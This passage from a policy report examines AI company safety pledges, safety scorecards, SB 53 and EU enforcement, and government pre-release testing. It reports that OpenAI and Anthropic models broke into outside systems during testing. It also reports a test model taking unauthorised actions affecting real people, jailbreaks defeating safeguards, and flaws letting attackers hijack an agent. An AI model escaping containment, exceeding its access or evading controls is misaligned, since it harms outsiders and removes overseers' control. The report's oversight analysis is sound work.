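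The scores also depend on which subjects are assessed. The five points OpenAI missed were for detecting insider threats, reporting a model's limitations, reporting its appropriate uses, empowering the trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. The scorecard for the White House pledge has no indicator for setting thresholds or stopping development, but SaferAI examined both. OpenAI's lowest SaferAI score, 28 per cent, was for analysing risks, which includes defining an acceptable level of risk.

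OpenAI's D+ for existential safety lowers its average in the index. Without that domain, its score would be between 2.4 and 2.5, enough for a C+. The index also counts real-world harm against OpenAI, including harm alleged in a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager. Neither of the percentage scores takes such harm into account.

The best way to isolate the effect of the scoring rule is to compare OpenAI's 33 per cent from SaferAI with its C+ for safety frameworks in the index. For that domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but left the grading to its own panel. The institute's evidence is more recent, but much of the gap must still come from the judges and their scale. SaferAI's researchers measured the distance from an ideal that no AI company approaches, while the panel used ordinary letter grades, in which a C means basic but incomplete.

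The scores measure different things, so none of them is the true one. The 83 per cent score is good evidence that OpenAI took some documented action on most of what it promised the White House. The 33 per cent score shows that outsiders cannot predict many of OpenAI's decisions from its framework alone. Neither score covers what OpenAI has done since. Even the index includes only evidence collected by 3 June 2026, before two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and the company paused work on Astra.

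### When silence counts as failure

All four scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues gave a 0 both when a document fell short and when they found no document. This rule is harsh because only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting. A company may protect its model weights very well and have good reasons not to describe how, yet it could still score a 0.

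Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a company could be keeping its word. They argue that the public may still judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made high-profile public promises and claim to support transparency. They add that at least one company was willing to disclose each practice on weight security, which suggests that the others could say more without helping thieves. This is a persuasive argument for more disclosure, but a score of 0 is still not evidence of bad security.

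Stelling and colleagues can defend their grades more easily, because they claim to grade only documents. They chose practices they think companies should describe publicly, and they interpret a low score as a sign that the framework, taken at face value, is inadequate. High scores are a bigger problem for them, because a company can score well for promises it does not keep or thresholds it sets too high to matter. They point to xAI, whose draft framework had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

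The Future of Life Institute tries to fill the gaps with a survey of the companies, but it has to assume that they answer truthfully. It admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses too little about them.

Adding a third score for "unknown" would fix part of this, because readers could see how many of a company's failures are based on evidence and how many on a lack of public information. But scoring silence as failure is fairer for the Seoul pledge than for the White House pledge. In point VII of the Seoul pledge, the signatories promised public transparency, with limited exceptions, so a company that publishes nothing has broken that promise, whatever it does in private.

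### How much the weights matter

Any overall score depends on how much weight each practice gets. Wang and colleagues weighted all 30 indicators equally, so a commitment they split into seven indicators counts for more than one they split into two. If the published data are rescored with equal weight for each of the eight commitments, the average company's score falls from 53 to 49 per cent and Microsoft moves ahead of Google. OpenAI stays first, with 85 per cent.

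SaferAI's ranking depends more on which headings are counted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, only because of its governance score. On the average of the other three headings, OpenAI scores 33 per cent and Anthropic 29, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Someone who thinks a good committee structure means little without measurable thresholds could reasonably prefer that order.

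Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to mean much, because the scorers say reasonable people could disagree about individual scores. Stelling and colleagues attribute the lead to Meta's more explicit description of how its models could cause harm and Google DeepMind's frequent use of optional wording. Other assessments, which also count research and safety reports, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

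Nobody can repeat this test on the AI Safety Index, because the institute publishes the evidence and the average grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and sets no fixed weights within a domain. It says that leaving the weights open lets experts emphasise what they consider critical, and acknowledges that this makes the grading somewhat less consistent. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies that fund research in their field, but publishing anonymous grades would protect them almost as well and would show whether they disagreed.

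### Graders who also campaign

Three of the four groups have an interest in the outcome beyond accuracy. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies and runs a dashboard of their policy changes and violations. It writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies' commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute has long advocated strong action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios noted in its coverage of the index. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which it then ranked third, and discloses this in its study.

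The institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several are prominent advocates. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded and leads Encode, and her colleague there, Nathan Calvin, rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the Codex dispute. The panel is therefore independent of the companies but not neutral about them, though this does not make Revanur's grades wrong.

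A campaigner's opinions can also influence the choice of questions. One indicator in the index records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still handle its current models responsibly. Another indicator records whether the company filled in the institute's survey, so declining to do so can lower its grade.

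Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It said businesses using such models can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator grades companies on whether they prevent customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard once the weights are public. But it does not explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks, because Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework and could do so whether its models are open or closed.

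The graders can best answer the charge of bias by showing their work. SaferAI published a reason, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, and Wang and colleagues published a justification and references for each of their 480. A company that disagrees can point to the exact score it thinks is wrong. The index offers less protection against bias because outsiders can check the evidence but not how each reviewer used it to reach a grade.

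Wang and colleagues also provide a partial check on the campaigners' grades. They worked at universities, although one of them, Rishi Bommasani, was separately involved in the EU's Code of Practice. Their study, SaferAI's and the index have four companies in common, and all three rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index borrows from SaferAI and all three reward companies that publish a lot. Even so, campaigning probably affects how harsh the grades are more than which companies come out ahead.

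## What happens when a company falls short

The Seoul text sets no penalty for breaking the pledge, names no one to decide whether a company has broken it, and provides no complaints procedure. A closing note in AGORA's copy says only that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, without specifying who should assess it. No company is known to have been formally sanctioned for breaking the Seoul pledge. The investigations and lawsuits of 2026 are based on state and European law.

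### Sanctions that need no law

The simplest sanction would be to remove a company from the list of signatories, but Britain does not appear to have done this. In June 2026 the change log on the government's page showed one update since publication, which added companies in February 2025. The list therefore still included the companies that had published nothing. Removal would be an odd punishment, because it would release the company from its promise. Britain could put more pressure on companies by linking to each one's framework and leaving a blank for any company without one.

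Host governments have been reluctant to criticise signatories. During the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, given reports that three of four developers had not yet provided the early access to models expected after Bletchley. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the new pledge a historic first. In its press release, the UK government promoted the halt commitment by stressing that Chinese and Emirati companies had accepted it. A government that presents a pledge as its own achievement would embarrass itself by later announcing that signatories had broken it.

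British parliamentarians were blunter in their open letter accusing Google in August 2025, but no penalty is known to have followed.

No company is known to have lost a government contract for breaking a summit promise. Purchasing could give governments strong leverage, because a ministry could refuse to buy from any signatory that has not published a framework, but the Seoul text does not mention it.

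There is no clear example of investors or employees forcing a company to keep a summit pledge. Investors have little reason to act while a breach costs the company nothing. Employees can see conduct that outsiders cannot, but they may risk their jobs by reporting it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now gives whistleblowers some protection.

### Lawsuits over misleading safety claims

A company that misdescribes its safety practices can be sued for deceiving the public. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and misled people about ChatGPT's risks, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Florida's attorney general called it the first such lawsuit by a state.

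More states became involved after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The coalition believed OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

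California went further in November and sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the claims cover both deceptive safety statements and the danger from the models.

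None of these cases is known to rely on the Seoul pledge, which would be hard to sue over. The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is definite, but a customer would struggle to show that a missing document caused any loss. The commitment to halt matters more to the public, but each company sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach. A specific false statement about a model's tests or safeguards would be easier to challenge.

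### How California made frameworks binding

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It notes that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must:

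- publish and follow a framework covering thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of model weights and risks from internal use;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments no later than the release of a new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

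These duties settle some questions that the Seoul text left open. For example, a delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report would now break the law if SB 53 covered the model.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a company fails to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can publish an allegation but cannot sue the company under this provision.

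### What counts as violating one's own framework

Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. Some breaches would be obvious, such as skipping a test that the framework requires before every release. But many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", and a court would struggle to find a violation if the company decided not to take that step.

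An ambiguous framework can protect a company in two ways. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, there would be no breach. If the court rejected that reading, OpenAI could still defend its public claims of compliance, because the ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That exemption would not excuse the failure to follow the framework.

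SB 53 also lets companies weaken their promises. It requires them to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but not to promise a halt. A company can delete a halt commitment if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic broadly followed this pattern when it withdrew its promise to pause. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law's minimum was "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

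Companies have an incentive to keep their promises vague, because precise promises give the attorney general more to enforce. Minimum standards for the content of frameworks would reduce that incentive.

The incident rules have gaps too. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but it did not clearly meet any of these definitions. Any reports that companies do file are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

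### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

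Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits address a weakness in California's approach, under which the attorney general may never hear of a breach that leaves no public trace. An auditor with access to internal records could find such a breach.

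The EU AI Act depends less on what a company chooses to promise. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a legal duty to assess and reduce those risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A company therefore cannot escape its legal duties by rewriting its framework or by declining to sign the Code, as Meta did.

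*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. A company with sales of $500 million could therefore be fined up to $15 million. California's limit is fixed at $1 million per violation, so the gap widens as a company's sales grow.

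### Enforcement up to December 2026

No company is known to have been fined under any of these laws for breaking a safety framework. The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported. In September, the group made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

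The Hugging Face break-in produced a much stronger response. California announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The lawsuit followed about six weeks later. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

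In October the EU's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It asked because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

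On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reported that, as of 6 December, the investigations were in preparation but had not opened.

The EU may struggle to prove a violation because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the law would not cover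 some of the dangers that safety frameworks are supposed to control.

The authorities have acted mostly after an intrusion that outsiders could see, with little sign of action over missing or weakened promises. A company that quietly fails to run a promised test may therefore still face little risk of enforcement.

### The voluntary pledges of autumn 2026

While regulators were investigating, companies signed three more sets of promises. Each covers some of the same ground as Seoul:

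| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 29 September | 9 November | Early December |
| Companies | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral | Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft |
| Deadlines | Added in December, for 31 December and 31 January | None | None reported |
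| Outside checks | An external auditor | Testing "where appropriate" | None reported |
| Penalty | None known | None known | None known; legal status unclear |

The White House accord does the most to fix the weaknesses of the Seoul pledge, which does not require an auditor. Companies agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee receive the findings, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). All six companies had also signed the Seoul pledge.

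The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

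These deadlines are useful because anyone can ask in January whether a company has named an auditor. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditor has no deadline to finish. A company could hire one on time and learn nothing for years. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the dated commitments requires publication. The board committee may be independent of management, but it is still part of the company it is judging.

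The accord's legal force is also doubtful. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes it as nonbinding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the new deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. The accord seems closer to a voluntary promise with deadlines than to a legal obligation.

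The Paris Call does less to address broken commitments. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, France and five other countries signed it alongside the companies, which promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help governments respond to incidents that a company would otherwise keep private. However, the declaration contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. Google and Meta did not sign.

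A company can break a commitment with little consequence. In June 2026, Mistral still had not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit, yet it was able to sign a new safety declaration in November. France could have required it to publish the overdue framework before signing.

The Dumfries House Principles are broader still. King Charles III invited developers and others to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the text. The ten principles include human control of AI, fairness, environmental protection and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Even a judge would find it difficult to decide whether a company had broken promises this general.

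### Whether reputation is enough

The best evidence for relying on reputation is that twelve signatories had published a framework, at least in draft, by March 2025, six months before California enacted SB 53. No penalty forced them to. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relationship with regulators.

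Voluntary promises are also quicker to change than laws, which matters while the methods for testing models are immature. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) says the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Another argument for voluntary promises is that a company facing fines will write vaguer promises and admit fewer problems. That is a reasonable worry about SB 53, although the law was already in force when OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold.

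The evidence against relying on reputation is stronger for promises that are harder to keep. Eight signatories had not published a suitable framework by the end of 2025, despite public scorecards and news coverage. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and remained at the top of the AI Safety Index. Reputation gives a company a reason to look safer than its rivals, but much less reason to stop when all of them are weakening their promises.

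Public pressure also depends on information that companies control. The AI Office needed its legal powers to request more information than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. Stelling and colleagues argue that without binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether companies' practices are adequate. They also find that frameworks often don't make clear who can veto a decision, which makes it harder to know whom to blame.

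The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. It was assessing a frontier developer's policy blueprint, which endorsed liability in principle but did not define the legal standard. Liability would make a company pay in proportion to the damage it caused, so it could deter a large developer more than a fixed fine of $1 million. But it is seriously limited for the worst risks, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

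Concern for reputation seems to be enough to get many prominent companies to publish a document, but there is little evidence that it can make a company keep an expensive promise. Independent audits with published results would strengthen this incentive and give regulators a chance to act before an incident. Neither the White House accord's dated commitments nor SB 53 requires both independent audits and publication of the results.

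## Government testing of models before release

Government testers in Britain and the United States have examined many frontier models, some before release and with their safeguards reduced or removed. Companies have fixed weaknesses the testers found, but there is no clear public case of a test result stopping a release. Companies also give access voluntarily. In September 2026 a request from the White House interrupted access for Britain, which had made testing a theme of the first summit.

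### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

According to the UK government's record of the Bletchley session, companies only recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, but British officials described the outcome in stronger terms. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK Government, 2023), the web page that introduces the record, states that the participants agreed to collaborate. A UK government press release presented the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their models. Sunak announced that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", a statement later quoted by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

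The record gives the leading role in testing to the government of the country where a model is developed, working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies present were American, so this gave the US government a stronger claim than the UK to test their models.

Britain had some reason to expect more access. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country early or priority access to their models, and at Bletchley he said companies had agreed to deepen the access they already gave. But "early or priority" access might mean access to a model months before its launch, or only priority use of one already on sale.

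### The reports of spring 2024

Politico reported in spring 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the report. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful public model. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

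The report may have missed some tests, because companies may not confirm a test if doing so would reveal an unannounced model. If the report was right, three of the four companies had fallen short of what Sunak announced, although none had broken a promise in the chair's record.

Google DeepMind's record later became less consistent. It did not give the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing the model in March 2025. The parliamentarians who that August accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises complained about this as well as the late safety report. However, nothing agreed at Bletchley or Seoul clearly required the company to share the model with Britain.

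### The American agreements

The American institute obtained written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the move as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements cover tests before and after release, research, and work in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Developers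 frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure any dangerous knowledge that a model's refusals would otherwise hide.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models not yet released. The total appears to include tests done after release, so it does not show that CAISI examined 40 models before release.

| Company | Access for the United States | Access for Britain |
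|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement since August 2024, later renegotiated | None for Claude 3 in 2024, as reported; regular tests later; none for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agreement since August 2024, later renegotiated | None by spring 2024, as reported; regular tests later; new models affected by the White House request of September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement since May 2026 | Some early access by spring 2024; none for Gemini 2.5 Pro before release |
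| Microsoft, xAI | Agreement since May 2026 | Unclear |
| Meta | Not among the agreements announced by May 2026 | None by spring 2024, as reported |

NIST's announcement gives no minimum period of access, so a company could supply a model a few days before launch and still say the government had tested it first.

### The review process of June 2026

President Trump set a time limit in June 2026, in an executive order that the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out. The order concerns hacking ability in particular. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process is meant to work:

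1. A small group of national security officials designs classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed the classified threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks a participating developer for access to that model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

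The 30 days are a maximum and end when the model is released to trusted partners, so the order doesn't guarantee any particular gap before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both versions ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance.

The administration settled the details of the tests in August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who announced this did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

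The review also applies only to closed models, which developers keep under their own control, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported. Open models need testing before release even more than closed ones with the same abilities, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if testers find a problem after its launch but cannot recall an open one.

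### How the White House interrupted British testing

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of American organisations without giving it to the British institute. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), it was the first Anthropic model released without the institute's pre-release tests. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reports about Claude 3, unless "first" means the first since regular testing began.

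Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

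A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. There is a reasonable case for this order, since the United States has the most direct authority over American companies and may need time to fix its own defences. But the British institute had usually tested models before release, so either the policy was new or it had not previously prevented such testing.

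The request arguably fits the wording agreed at Bletchley, where governments accepted responsibility for models developed in their own countries. But it undermines the agreement's purpose, because the same participants, including the United States, stressed the benefits of international cooperation on pre-deployment testing. The British institute could presumably examine the public versions after launch, but its findings would come too late to affect the release.

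On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allows the companies to share models but does not require them to.

### One test from access to publication

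Britain and the United States completed their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

Anthropic gave both institutes access before the launch. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared the results with those of earlier models, including Anthropic's previous version and models from OpenAI. A raw score on a set of hacking exercises is hard to interpret by itself, but a large improvement over a model already on sale suggests that the new release adds danger.

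The institutes sent their findings to Anthropic before the launch and published a joint report in November, about four weeks after it. The American testers got round the built-in safeguards in most cases with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. They noted that other AI systems had the same weakness.

Anthropic released the model anyway. That was not necessarily reckless, because weak safeguards matter less when a model has little dangerous ability. The company received the findings in time to act on them and decided for itself whether to release the model. The public learned of the findings only after the model was available. The institutes published a similar joint report on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024.

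American results have since become harder to find. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without such reports, outsiders may know that a model was tested but not whether it did badly.

### What testers could do about a serious risk

If British testers found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, they could warn the company, brief ministers and allied governments, or publish their findings. Nothing agreed at the summits would let them order a delay, and the halt commitment made in Seoul leaves the company to decide whether to hold the model back.

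A public warning would put the most pressure on the company, but criminals could learn from it which model to look for, and the institute might lose access to later models. A private warning to the company's home government could work better, because that government has other powers. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the Trump administration placed an export control order on Anthropic in June 2026, and that the company pulled its newest models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls are an imprecise tool for AI safety, but they have legal force, which test results lack.

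The British institute therefore needs American companies to provide their models, and it may need the American government to act on the institute's findings.

### Tests that changed a safeguard or a release

The best evidence that government testing has influenced developers concerns safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

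British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some of the reports led to engineering changes. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

These accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, but they are fairly strong evidence because the companies described specific flaws and admitted failures that their own staff had missed. The accounts show that testers improved products, one of the aims NIST gives for the agreements. Neither company reported delaying a launch because of the findings.

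The clearest case of a government changing a release came in June 2026, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Axios also reported that OpenAI agreed. A version of the model was generally available by July.

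This is strong evidence that a White House request can slow a release, but weak evidence that testing can. OpenAI and the administration considered the model roughly equal to Mythos, but neither report attributes that judgement to a CAISI test, and officials could have relied on OpenAI's own results. Crediting the testers would require a record showing that their findings reached the White House before the request and that officials relied on them.

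### Objections to government testing, and the replies

Companies have good reason to worry about security, because an unreleased model is valuable to rivals and foreign intelligence services, and a version without safeguards would be especially useful to criminals. A company can limit the risk by running the model on its own servers, so that testers can query it without receiving the weights. The American agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, which offers further protection.

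Tests can also endanger outsiders. In July 2026, during a British cybersecurity test, a model took unauthorised actions that affected a real software project and people who had no part in the test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The institute has since strengthened its monitoring and the barriers around its test environments.

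The incident is a reason to change the terms of testing. Testers have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, so the test environment must contain the model even when it ignores its instructions. An access agreement should specify who controls the model's internet connection, who can stop a test, and who must warn outsiders if something goes wrong. Companies would need the same rules for their own tests, because OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

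Short testing periods are harder to fix. Automated questions may take hours, but an uplift trial needs human participants and time to train and assess them. Thirty days could be too short, even if a company allowed the whole period. Testers can prepare on earlier models and continue after release, as CAISI's agreements provide. But a finding after release is much less useful if the company has already published the weights or if businesses depend on the product. Companies could give testers an early version during training, then a shorter look at the final one to check what had changed.

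Some critics also doubt whether government testers are independent enough. Under the June order, the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, since they have secure facilities and do not rely on developers for money. This would add time and cost, although many of the centres already hold government contracts. It would improve the quality of the tests but leave the final decision with the agencies.

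The hardest objection to answer is that voluntary access depends on companies' goodwill. A company has good reason to accept tests when it expects useful advice, but less when a test might delay an important product. The events of September 2026 also showed that a willing company may still withhold a model if its own government asks. Defenders of voluntary access can point out that companies have shared versions of their models without safeguards, which a reluctant company under a legal duty might resist or delay doing. Cooperation also helps the company, because government specialists find flaws before attackers do.

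A law could require developers to give testers the most capable models, open or closed, for a set period before release, in a version suitable for dangerous-capability tests. Testers could publish the dates, the version they examined and any unresolved serious concern, while keeping the technical details secret. Companies could still voluntarily share more than the law required, but they could no longer decide whether a test happened.

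## What became of the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States still run the testing bodies they announced in the week of the Bletchley summit, but both countries have dropped "safety" from the names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It no longer focuses on bias, but otherwise does most of what its founders promised. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It then tested more models than before, but stopped publishing its results in 2026.

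A government can keep an AI safety institute open and still abandon the commitment behind it. The institute's stated mission can show whether the government has dropped a risk it founded the institute to study, and its publications can show whether research continues. Its powers and partners also matter, because it needs access to models and enough independence to report unwelcome results. A new name proves little unless the mission, research, powers or partners have also changed.

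### What Britain promised in 2023

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 by making the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. The taskforce had spent four months learning to evaluate frontier models. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

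The government listed four areas for the first tests: misuse by criminals and other attackers, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. Harm to society included biased outputs, discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to democracy. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

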